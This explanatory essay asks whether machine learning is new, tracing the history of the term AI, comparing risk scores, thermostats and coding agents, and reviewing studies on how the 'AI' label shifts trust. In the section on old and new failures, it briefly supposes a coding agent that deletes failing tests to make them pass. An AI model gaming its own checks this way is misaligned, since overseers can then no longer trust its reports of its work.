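# Is machine learning old news? What has been called artificial intelligence, and what continuity with older systems means for safety

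## What does it mean to ask whether machine learning is old news?

Machine learning is a way of building a system by fitting its adjustable numbers to data instead of writing all its rules by hand. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI), from face recognition to chatbots, is built this way. Machine learning is related to statistics, where people fit formulas to data to make predictions, and to control engineering, where people build machines that hold a temperature or a speed steady. People disagree about how close these connections are and whether anything about danger or law follows from them.

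Artificial intelligence is the vaguer term. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal, and people have since applied it to a changing set of machines. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender lists some of the programs now called AI, which calculate the shape of a protein, play chess, translate, match photographs of the same face, or generate text. Bender advises that any discussion of AI needs a working definition suited to its purpose, or it risks incoherence.

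Politicians who seem to disagree about whether AI is new may be talking about different things. In a French parliamentary report of late 2024, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin state that AI is not new and link it to the birth of computing. In September 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, told the United Nations that the most advanced AI should be called "super intelligence", a proposal that Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, treats as one more misleading metaphor. The French legislators were describing the age of the whole field, whereas Trump wanted to rename only its latest products.

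### A risk score, a thermostat and a coding agent

A statistical model is a formula with numbers estimated from data, used to describe or predict something. Suppose a landlord notes the floor area and rent of two hundred flats and draws the straight line that fits them best. Fitting the line means choosing two numbers, a base rent and a price per square metre. The landlord can then use the line to estimate the rent of a flat that was not on the list.

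A risk score is only slightly more elaborate. A court might consult one before releasing a defendant to await trial. A clerk enters the defendant's age, number of earlier arrests and number of missed court dates. A logistic regression then adds up the weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, say 0.3, that the defendant will miss the next hearing. To set the weights, a program searches for the values that make the predicted probabilities best match what earlier defendants did. Analysts then check the result on held-out cases, which were not used in the fitting. The score's behaviour therefore depends on the analysts who chose the inputs and the outcome to predict, the old records that determined the weights, and the official who decided how high a score has to be before it counts against a person. Nobody picked the weights one by one, but there are only a few of them and anyone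 with the formula can read them. Computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's *machines of ruthless efficiency* lists parole and healthcare decisions made by machine-learning models among the harms "definitely already happening".

A control loop is a device that repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. It needs no records of the past. A household thermostat takes in the air temperature and the dial setting, and puts out a single signal that switches the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The room then warms or cools, the sensor registers the change, and the cycle repeats. A boiler on a timer has no such loop, because it burns for its set hour whatever the temperature of the house. A thermostat's behaviour depends on both the resident, who sets the dial, and the engineer, who decided how far the temperature may drift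 before the switch flips.

The coding agent takes longer to explain because it is built in layers. The lowest is a neural network, made of simple calculating units that each receive numbers from the units before them, weight and combine those numbers, and pass on the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training as showing the network examples and, whenever its output is wrong, adjusting the strengths of its connections, or weights, to improve the next attempt. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no programmer has defined either. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

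A large language model is a very large neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. Most are transformers, a type of network with a mechanism called attention, which emphasises the words most relevant to the passage. This first stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

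An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is an agent that writes software. It takes in a request in ordinary language ("find out why users are being logged out, and fix it"), the project's files, and any messages the computer returns. It produces changes to the files and commands to run. The scaffolding runs the commands and feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next step, and this repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it.

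It is harder to say who set the agent's behaviour than who set the thermostat's. A great many people wrote the text the model learned from, most of them without this use in mind. The developers selected that text and decided what to reward, other engineers may have written the scaffolding, and the user supplied the goal, perhaps in one careless sentence. The model has far too many weights for anyone to read them as they would those of a risk score, and researchers still have a poor understanding of how such models work internally.

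Distinguishing the model from the product around it also helps. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of the trained numbers and the architecture that holds them, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. By these definitions, the language model is one part of the coding agent. Two agents can share a model but behave differently because their scaffolding gives them different tools and permissions.

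### Four questions that pass for one

"Is machine learning old news?" can mean at least four things: whether the methods are old, whether the name is old, whether the failures are old, and whether existing rules already cover them. People easily switch between these meanings, often within a single sentence.

The question about methods is when people first had a technique and how much has changed since. The answer depends on which part of a machine one looks at. The coding agent uses weighted sums, as the risk score does, and it acts, observes and acts again, as the thermostat does. But it was also pre-trained on text from across the internet, and Bengio and colleagues attribute many of the latest gains to techniques applied after pre-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. A historian could therefore arrive at three different ages by dating the components, the way they are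 combined, or the scale at which they are used.

Asking how old the name is means asking when people began to call particular machines "artificial intelligence". The term goes back to 1955, but that date does not settle when people began to use it for any particular machine. There is also no agreed boundary around what counts as AI. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest proposes a very wide one in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2026), which treats AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour to a greater or lesser extent. Guest's examples include the abacus, which is compared with mental arithmetic, and the alarm clock, which is compared with the knocker-upper, a person whom workers once paid to wake them. A thermostat would presumably qualify too, since it saves somebody from having to watch a thermometer. AI is very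 old under a definition this wide, but that is a result of the definition and does not show what anyone in 1950 would have called an alarm clock.

Whether the failures are old is a question about harm, and answering it requires a rule for when two failures count as the same. A thermostat mounted above a radiator senses warm air and leaves the rest of the room cold. A risk score that counts earlier arrests will rate people higher if they live where the police patrol most, even if they behave no differently from people elsewhere. A coding agent told to make failing tests pass might delete the tests. One observer will see the same fault in all three, because each relies on a poor measure of what people wanted. Another will object that the thermostat cannot move its own sensor, whereas the agent can alter the tests used to judge its work. Both have the facts right. Carlini notes that researchers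 in responsible AI have warned about harm to real people for more than a decade, a history that bears on the risk score in particular.

Finally, a machine's age is a poor guide to whether existing rules cover it. Sun and colleagues discuss three cases. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT under the General Data Protection Regulation, a European law on personal data that had applied since 2018, before the chatbot existed. Its maker, OpenAI, got the service restored by adding disclosures. But this remedy applied only to the service, not to the underlying model, in which personal data may already have been embedded. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, and placed the fault in their application rather than in the underlying model. In the third case, regulators argued that Clearview AI, an American company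 with a face-recognition system trained on up to three billion images, violated privacy rights. The company answered that its algorithm was separate from its database. Clearview still operates in most of the United States but not in the European Union, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy law. Whether existing rules cover a piece of software may therefore depend on where it is used.

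The same machine can be old in one sense and new in another. A household thermostat uses an old method and falls under ordinary rules on electrical goods, yet few buyers would call it AI. A vendor could put a formula that statisticians have known for decades into a new risk-scoring product and advertise it as "AI-powered", giving an old method a recent name. If a court that had never used risk scores then bought the product, a mistake familiar to statisticians would affect people it had never affected before. Whether the law treated the product as AI would depend on a legal definition, not on the advertising. Few people would dispute that a coding agent is AI, but it is harder to say whether its method, its effects on people and the legal questions it raises are new, and each of these needs separate evidence. A diagram of its neural network will show where the method came from, but not whether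 a computer misuse statute written with human intruders in mind covers an agent that enters the wrong computer network.

### Why people argue about it

Much of the heated disagreement comes from claims that AI is "only" code or statistics. In a June 2023 essay against fears of AI, the investor Marc Andreessen described AI as "math – code – computers" and called the idea that it will decide to kill people a "superstitious handwave" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported his claim as being that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He infers what the machine cannot do from what it is made of. *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (TechTalks, 2023), published the same month, argued more technically that a language model only produces patterns consistent with its "learned statistics", that this is not reasoning, and that the models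 have difficulty when a task calls for other patterns. The last claim can be tested, and later results count against it. By 2025, language models trained to work through intermediate steps were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, though this does not settle whether to call what they do reasoning.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, gave a newer version in April 2026, telling an audience that a data centre contains "software running on top of computers" and that "It's not an alien". The transcripts by The Singju Post and Shimabukuro (2026) agree on those words, and both show that Huang had just described the same software as able to perceive, understand and reason. Calling it software therefore meant something closer to "nothing to be afraid of" than to "weak", and that claim needs its own argument. Huang drew the political conclusion in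 July, in the interview behind Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), calling talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and urging policymakers not to restrict the technology over scenarios that have not materialised.

Calling AI "statistics" can be a warning rather than a reassurance. The mathematician Hannah Fry says in *Beware the perils of artificial intelligence* that statistics is about uncertainty, so with AI there is always a chance of error. Some who prefer the plainer word are making a point about language. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in a 2023 interview quoted by Gruber (2023), says he would have named the field "applied statistics" and thinks a different phrase in the 1950s might have spared everyone much confusion. Nobody wants that name, he says in the longer extract Grimmett gives, because it is "not as sexy".

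Claiming that something is unprecedented has its uses too. It draws attention. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over public debate about AI at least once a year since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, coordinated an open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments". The claim can also help raise money. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, meant to appeal to funders and set the work apart from cybernetics, the related study of feedback and communication in machines and living things. In Bender's view, grouping unrelated programs under one name still creates the illusion of a single technology that can learn anything. That criticism is fair when applied to a protein predictor and a chess program, but weaker when applied to large language models, since one such model can translate, summarise and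 write code.

Motives are a poor way to settle the matter because every side has them. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang said in September 2026 that there was so much talk of cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. Sellers of security software do profit from alarm, but Nvidia also profits when customers keep buying chips. Trump, in his speech at the United Nations, presented "super intelligence" as a race the United States had to win.

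Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may bring in measures that do nothing or do harm, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public exposed. A legislator who mistakes a new danger for an old one will tend to wait, relying on rules that do not cover it. The opposite mistake leads to a new statute for a problem that proper enforcement of an existing one would have handled.

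## Which machines have been called artificial intelligence since 1955?

Most systems now sold as AI are neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks of around 1980 left out. Since 1955, researchers, funders and companies have moved the name "artificial intelligence" from one kind of machine to another. The historian Thomas Haigh traced these changes in five columns for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* between 2023 and 2025.

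Haigh's first column, *Conjoined Twins* (2023), starts before the term existed, when some writers called any computer a thinking machine. In Edmund Berkeley's 1949 book *Giant Brains*, such a machine only had to handle information, pass it from one part to another and have flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers. The founders of AI meant something narrower. One of them, Herbert Simon, believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem, but not when it solved an equation numerically or worked out a payroll. AI researchers came to define their job as programming computers to do whatever people did well and computers still did badly.

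### The proposal of 1955

McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a grant proposal he wrote with Minsky and other colleagues, dated 31 August 1955. They suggested that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the next summer, working from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

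The proposers listed seven topics: how to write programs that take full advantage of computers, how to make a computer use language, "neuron nets", how to measure the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. Under "neuron nets" they asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Two of the four proposers, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, had already studied neural nets, Minsky in his doctoral thesis and Rochester in computer simulations. Statistics was not among the topics, although another proposer, Claude Shannon, had developed the statistical theory of information.

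John McCarthy later gave two reasons for the name "artificial intelligence". In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalls editing a volume of papers with Shannon, who insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies* so as not to seem arrogant. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". In his review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he says he also wanted to avoid association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided, and to avoid having either to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or to argue with him.

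These memories were recorded decades later and concern ambition and rivalry more than money, but they still fit Bender's description of the name as marketing. McCarthy also gives the summer project some of the credit for the enthusiasm, rather than "a blank stare", that he and Minsky met when they asked for an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958.

The meeting produced little. The Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 the organisers had requested, most participants came for short periods, and those already working on the subject mostly continued as before. Not everyone adopted the name. Simon and a colleague, Allen Newell, kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years, and British researchers held a symposium in 1958 on the "Mechanization of Thought Processes".

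### How neural networks ended up outside

Newell and Simon had arrived at Dartmouth with a program that proved theorems in logic. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) remembers the field up to the early 1960s as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening", in which everybody interested in mechanical accounts of the mind went to the same conferences. By 1965 these researchers had split, mainly over what kind of system to build. Some described intelligent machines by continuously varying quantities, using differential equations, networks of simulated neurons, or statistics. Others wrote programs that manipulate symbols, such as words or logical statements, according to rules, an approach now known as symbolic AI.

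Each group chose tasks that suited its methods. The people who worked with continuous quantities tried to make machines learn to recognise letters, speech and images. They called this pattern recognition, and most of them ended up in electrical engineering departments. The people who worked with symbols concentrated on puzzles, games and proofs, joined the new computer science departments, and kept the name AI. Machine translation began as part of the work on intelligent machines but moved into a separate field called computational linguistics.

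In 1971 the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell thought this only confirmed a split that had already happened. He was a leader of the symbolic side and warned readers about his own bias, but he found the separation his side had made peculiar, since by almost any account pattern recognition and AI should be a single field.

The best-known machine on the other side of that border was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. It learned to recognise images by adjusting 512 weights that connected a crude 400-pixel camera to eight outputs. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (2024) that Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the men now remembered as the founders of AI. In 1969 Minsky, who had helped to put "neuron nets" into the Dartmouth proposal, published a book with Seymour Papert showing that a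 perceptron with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed the limit, but researchers needed a way to adjust the weights in all the layers, and no method was widely noticed until 1986.

Textbooks fixed the new boundary. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, 2024) counts seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, all by authors with degrees from MIT or Stanford. The most widely adopted, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentions neural networks, even though he specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became its main rival, gives them two sentences, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. Haigh describes the major textbooks of the period as entirely symbolic. That seems right, but the seven also include a 1973 book on pattern recognition by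 Richard Duda and Peter Hart, so the separation was not complete.

"Exclusion" may also be too strong a word. Haigh cites another historian, Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition had always been a largely distinct research community, much of it in engineering schools. Many of its members already called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning in the 1950s and 1960s. If Mendon-Plasek is right, much of what is now called AI comes from researchers who had little interest in using that name for their work.

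AI grew within its narrower scope. Membership of the main American special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Haigh cites this growth in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) to dispute the many accounts that describe 1974 to 1980 as a first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapsed.

### Expert systems become business logic

In the 1980s, "artificial intelligence" came to mean mainly expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. To build one, an engineer interviewed the specialist and turned the answers into rules of the form "if this, then that". The engineer then ran the rules on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that produced it, and asked the specialist what to change. The most famous commercial example, XCON, turned customers' requirements for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers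 into detailed configurations. It began with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Promoters often preferred the term "expert system" because it was less controversial than "artificial intelligence". At a conference in 1984, during the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big projects failed, funding dried up and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Much of this had come true by the end of the decade. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire specialists to maintain it. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

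The method survived the collapse of the market. Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* that the industry rebranded the same basic idea as "business logic" in the 1990s, and that rule-based automation became central to network security. For example, a bank program might turn down any loan applicant whose debts exceed half of their income. A vendor might have sold that program as an expert system in 1985 and as business logic in 1995 without changing a rule. By 2010, according to Haigh's counts from a large collection of English texts, writers mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak.

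### Speech recognition and the turn to probability

Meanwhile, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek was making progress on speech recognition with hardly any rules about language. The group used a statistical model that guessed each word partly from which words tend to follow one another, while other researchers assumed that a machine would need extensive knowledge of grammar and the world to work out what somebody had said. The model needed a vast amount of text, which was hard to find in the 1970s. The richest source was a collection of legal documents, about 100 million words in all, that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

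IBM did not regard this work as AI, but ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had classed its own speech recognition programme of the 1970s as an AI initiative. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University, who also built speech recognition systems, received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as an AI researcher.

Haigh uses the IBM case to show how unstable the category is, but does not say why IBM drew the line where it did. McCarthy's recollections in *The Dartmouth Conference* suggest one reason. He says IBM became "intolerant of AI" in 1959 and remained so until about 1983, which covers most of the period in which Jelinek's group was building its system. If he is right, the group had good reason to avoid the name whatever its methods were, though one outsider's memory is weak evidence. IBM later promoted its Watson system as artificial intelligence. In 2011 Watson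 beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, largely by finding phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the clue.

Early AI programs mostly used logics in which a statement was either true or false. Some expert systems gave a degree of confidence in their conclusions, but they calculated it from arbitrarily assigned rules. In the 1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California developed Bayesian networks, which link beliefs and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. A wet lawn, for example, makes it more likely that it rained overnight, and learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely again. Pearl set out the method in a 1988 book. Stuart Russell, whose 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig became the standard one, says that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few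 years.

*The History of AI*, a set of lecture slides by Haigh, separates three shifts that people often treat as a single shift from logic to statistics. One was to Pearl's networks, which did not depend on huge quantities of data. Another was to statistical language models, which did depend on such data but were not neural networks. The third was to neural networks, which mostly classified things and did not generate text or images until much more recently. Pearl has little regard for the methods that eventually became dominant, which he has described as "just fitting a curve to data".

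### Neural networks as "machine learning"

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams offered an answer to the problem of training many-layered networks. Over the next 25 years researchers revived neural networks, largely outside the leading AI laboratories, and Hinton's group in Toronto was central to the revival. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques.

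Until recently, promoters usually called such systems machine learning, deep learning or big data. Haigh says this was because the collapse of the 1980s had stigmatised the term AI, and because neural network specialists felt more comfortable outside the AI associations, which symbolic researchers dominated. By the 2010s, the specialists' own conference, founded in 1987, was much larger than the main American AI conference. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011 and invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, few were interested.

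Haigh's own experience shows how quickly people forgot the earlier history. In 1994, as a student at Manchester, Haigh interviewed the head of the university's AI group, who named neural networks as the field's most recent success. Haigh was startled to reread this decades later, having learned that neural networks dated from the field's earliest days. Computer scientists had considered them old and discredited in the late 1970s, but by the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting. Researchers could now train networks with several layers, but many of the people excited by the method did not know that it was a revival.

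Accounts differ on when the name AI came back. *AI as IA* (2025) dates its rise as a buzzword outside computer science to about 2010. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh places the revival in the 2020s. Haigh's word counts show mentions of artificial intelligence still falling in 2010, and the boom that followed a neural network's victory in a 2012 image recognition contest was at first called a boom in "machine learning". Wooldridge wrote in a 2021 book that many machine learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to have their work labelled AI, but Haigh thinks this was out of date by the time it was printed.

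The revival of the term "artificial intelligence" is unusual because the computer industry normally gives new names to old ideas. Haigh thinks companies returned to the old name because the public already knew it from films, novels and games, whereas "large language model" sounds technical and unfamiliar. This is plausible, but Haigh offers it as a conviction, without direct evidence of why particular companies chose the term. Haigh reports that by 2025, a colleague who mentioned "artificial intelligence" almost certainly meant systems that generate text or images.

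### Would "applied statistics" have been a better name?

Ted Chiang prefers to call the field "applied statistics", a name that fits current AI better than earlier AI. Haigh concedes in *Between the Booms* that most current AI works by modelling the statistical properties of large datasets, but he calls the history that Chiang implies "quite wrong", because the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability".

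The record mostly supports Haigh. Newell and Simon's theorem prover searched a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to skip unpromising branches. XCON applied rules that people had written down. Newell recalls that early AI researchers were proud that their programs contained no multiplications, an operation that statistical methods rely on.

Statistical work did exist at the edges of AI. Duda and Hart wrote their textbook on pattern recognition, and Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I.*, describes mid-century neural networks as "probabilistic, associative systems" whose designers deliberately made room for intuition and emotion. A history of AI that went from those networks to Jelinek and on to today's language models would look statistical throughout, but it would leave out most of what AI researchers did for about thirty years. In the slides for *Artificial Intelligence: The History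 of a Brand*, Haigh objects to histories that treat one facet of AI, these days often statistics, as the whole.

Chiang's phrase, "applied statistics", probably would not have prevented much confusion, because it would have been wrong for decades before it became roughly right. A 1983 AI textbook retitled *Applied Statistics* would have covered search trees and logic, while some of the best statistical work on language was going on at IBM under another name.

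Chiang's case against words such as "learn" and "understand" is stronger, because it does not depend on which methods a machine uses. Haigh makes a similar point about the perceptron, whose adjustable weights sounded more like parts of a brain once people called them neurons.

### Three explanations for the drift

The oldest explanation is the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is understood. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that once AI researchers solve a problem, people no longer count the solution as evidence of intelligence and other fields absorb it, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the idea its best-known form, usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done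 yet". Haigh gives Tesler's wording as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which is a claim about what impresses people rather than what they call a technology.

Chess fits this explanation well. The first chess programs could barely complete a game, and smartphone programs can now beat grandmasters, but few people regard a chess program as intelligent. People also don't think that a computer needs intelligence to plan a route. They may once have reasonably believed that good chess required general intelligence, and then learned from the programs that it did not. As early as 1983, Newell noticed that sceptics had changed their objections in a similar way. In the 1940s they denied that machines could have purposes, in the 1950s they denied that machines could be intelligent, and in the 1960s some said that machines might solve problems but could never really learn.

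The AI effect does not explain what happened to neural networks. They stopped being called AI when leading researchers thought they did not work, and were called AI again after they had started to work very well. Expert systems fit the AI effect only partly. Useful rule-based programs survived under a duller name, as McCorduck would expect, but vendors changed the name after a market collapse, not after a success. Large language models also fit poorly, because vast numbers of people use them every day and still call them AI. A defender of the AI effect could reply that researchers do not yet understand these models well, so only half of the condition is met. Some people already describe the models as mere code or statistics, much as Brooks would have predicted, but they generally still call them AI.

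Haigh's own explanation is that AI is a brand. This is not meant as an insult, since Haigh thinks every academic discipline is a brand in some sense. Haigh's slides on the subject say that brands mark ownership, as McCarthy did when he chose a name that kept Wiener out. Brands also sell things, from research projects to start-up companies, and connect modest products to grand promises. They can become tarnished, and they can outlive their original products. Haigh concludes that whether people call a piece of work AI depends more on who did it, where, and who paid for it than on its technical content. In January 2025, Haigh announced that MIT Press would publish a book version with the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. It does not appear to have come out yet. Haigh's web page about the project does not mention publication, but the page was out of date when last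 archived in September 2026.

The best evidence for the brand explanation comes from cases in which two groups did nearly the same thing and only one called it AI. Speech recognition is one such case, and route-finding, which Haigh describes in *Conjoined Twins*, is another. In 1968, three researchers programming a robot to navigate published an algorithm called A*, and all three became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related algorithm for the same job, but he had no connection to AI, and nobody called his algorithm AI. The AI effect cannot explain the difference, because both algorithms worked and people understood both.

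The brand explanation is weak because it seems able to fit almost any history. It attributes researchers' avoidance of the name to a tarnished brand and their adoption of it to a strong one. It also tends to hide technical reasons. Newell and Simon did gain when neural networks disappeared from the textbooks, but nobody at the time had a good general method for training networks with several layers, and Rich's verdict that such programs had not succeeded was defensible in 1983. Branding also doesn't explain chess very well, since no rival institution took chess away from AI. Haigh's account of chess is close to the AI effect, because if AI means programming what existing methods cannot do, fewer problems count as AI each time those methods improve.

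Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The Dartmouth list supports this, since it groups neural networks, language and the theory of computation under one heading. Bender also observes that AI consists of separate problems, such as translation or planning, each with its own researchers, conferences and journals. When AI is out of fashion, these researchers continue their work without using the name. The British mathematician James Lighthill raised a related objection in a 1973 report for the body that funded British science. According to Haigh, Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on the brain, but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence that was supposed to unite the two.

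Bender's "never" is probably too strong. From about 1970 to the late 1980s, a student taking an AI course could expect to learn how to search through possibilities and represent knowledge in symbols. Newell thought AI had arguably kept to one paradigm, or at most two, throughout its history. Bender could answer that this coherence existed mainly in the classroom, while ARPA was funding speech recognition under the same name. Haigh gives that answer some support by describing the textbooks as mostly detailed accounts of highly specialised systems, few of which anyone ever used outside a demonstration. Bender's claim explains why the name could move so easily, but not why neural networks lost it in the 1960s and regained it half a century later. Explaining that requires looking at which methods were working and who was paying for them.

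## Does calling a system AI change how people treat it?

Calling a system AI can change how people judge it, but researchers have found effects in both directions. In one set of experiments, after a forecasting system made a bad mistake, people trusted it more if the researchers had described it as AI. In another, people were less willing to buy a television when its description included the words "artificial intelligence". Companies also have a financial reason to use the name, and American regulators have fined some of them for using it falsely.

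### Ten names for decision-making software

Journalists, policymakers and researchers use many names for software that makes or supports decisions about people. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, to test whether the choice of name matters. They varied the name, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program", "statistical model" and "artificial intelligence", and measured what properties laypeople expected of a system and how they evaluated systems in particular uses.

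The name given to a system affected how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. Of ten common terms, "artificial intelligence" suggested the most complex machine, ahead of "algorithm", "automated system" and "decision support system".

Participants are not irrational to judge a system by its name when they know nothing else about it. The name is evidence, because most things sold as AI probably are more complex than most things sold as computer programs. The inference is wrong only when both names refer to the same machine, which a participant has no way of knowing.

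Langer and colleagues also worried that two research teams could study similar software under different names and reach different conclusions. Candrian and Scherer (2023) give a possible example in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*. In two earlier studies, participants considered software that assesses job applicants and recommends whom to reject. They preferred a human manager in the study that called the software an "algorithm", but preferred the software in the study that called it "AI". The studies may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

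### After a bad forecast

Candrian and Scherer ran three online experiments. In the first, 286 people predicted the first-year grades of real college students over 12 rounds. In each round they saw information about a student and a forecast of the student's grade. The researchers told half of them that the forecast came from an "algorithmic" system and the other half that it came from an "AI" system, but gave both groups identical forecasts. The forecasts were nearly perfect for five rounds, wrong by more than 20% in the sixth, and nearly perfect again after that.

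After the error, participants who thought the system was AI rated their confidence in it at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 57 for those who thought it was algorithmic. The "algorithmic" group also rated a similar error in future as more likely, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Candrian and Scherer infer that people see an algorithm's mistake as a permanent fault but expect an AI system to learn from its mistakes.

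The second experiment, with 657 people, used the prices of stocks and cryptocurrencies. For stocks, trust after the error was again higher for "AI", at 66 against 59. For cryptocurrencies, which participants had read were much harder to predict, trust was 68 against 65, a difference that could have been chance. Candrian and Scherer conclude that people blame the machine less when the task is hard. Their evidence is weak, because a direct test did not show that the gap was larger for stocks than for cryptocurrencies.

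In the third experiment, 561 people forecast stock prices, and half of them received an explanation of the system's error. Just after the error, trust was 65 for the system called "AI" and 60 for the one called "algorithmic", with or without the explanation. But the explanation helped trust in the "algorithmic" system recover faster and removed a small gap in satisfaction between the two systems.

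However, Candrian and Scherer changed both the system's name and the description of how it works. Participants' ratings in the first experiment reflected those descriptions. On a seven-point scale from mechanical repetition to learning and adapting, they rated the "algorithmic" system 3.0 and the "AI" system 6.5. Participants may have treated the systems differently because they were told that one learns and the other follows fixed rules, and they might have done so even if neither had been called AI.

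### Less flattering results

Mesut Cicek and colleagues showed people identical descriptions of smart televisions, except that one group's version included the term "artificial intelligence". Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that products described as using AI were consistently less popular. Cicek attributes this to the term lowering "emotional trust". Fortune (2024) describes a comparison of the labels "AI-powered" and "high tech", which involved about 200 participants and products ranging from vacuum cleaners to health services. Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, told the magazine that purchase intention fell "in every single case".

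These findings are compatible with Candrian and Scherer's. The shoppers had only a description of the product, whereas the forecasters had already seen the system perform well five times. A name that makes people wary of an unfamiliar product could make them forgiving of one they have seen work, though neither team tested this.

The result also depends on which words researchers compare. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" in two studies with 115 and 568 participants. The tasks were predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. The larger study measured behaviour as well as opinion, using the "weight of advice", which is the fraction of the distance that people move from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 120 and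 settles on 110 has a weight of advice of 0.5. On both tasks, people preferred the "algorithm" and followed its advice more. "Chatbot" names a particular kind of AI product, so this result does not show how people would have responded to "AI".

Sometimes the name has made no measurable difference. *What's in a name?* surveyed 93 staff in a regional health system that was introducing decision-support software. The questions used either "artificial intelligence" or "augmented human intelligence", chosen at random. Average answers to the six questions differed by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale, and no difference was statistically significant. But the survey was designed to detect differences larger than 0.8 points, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

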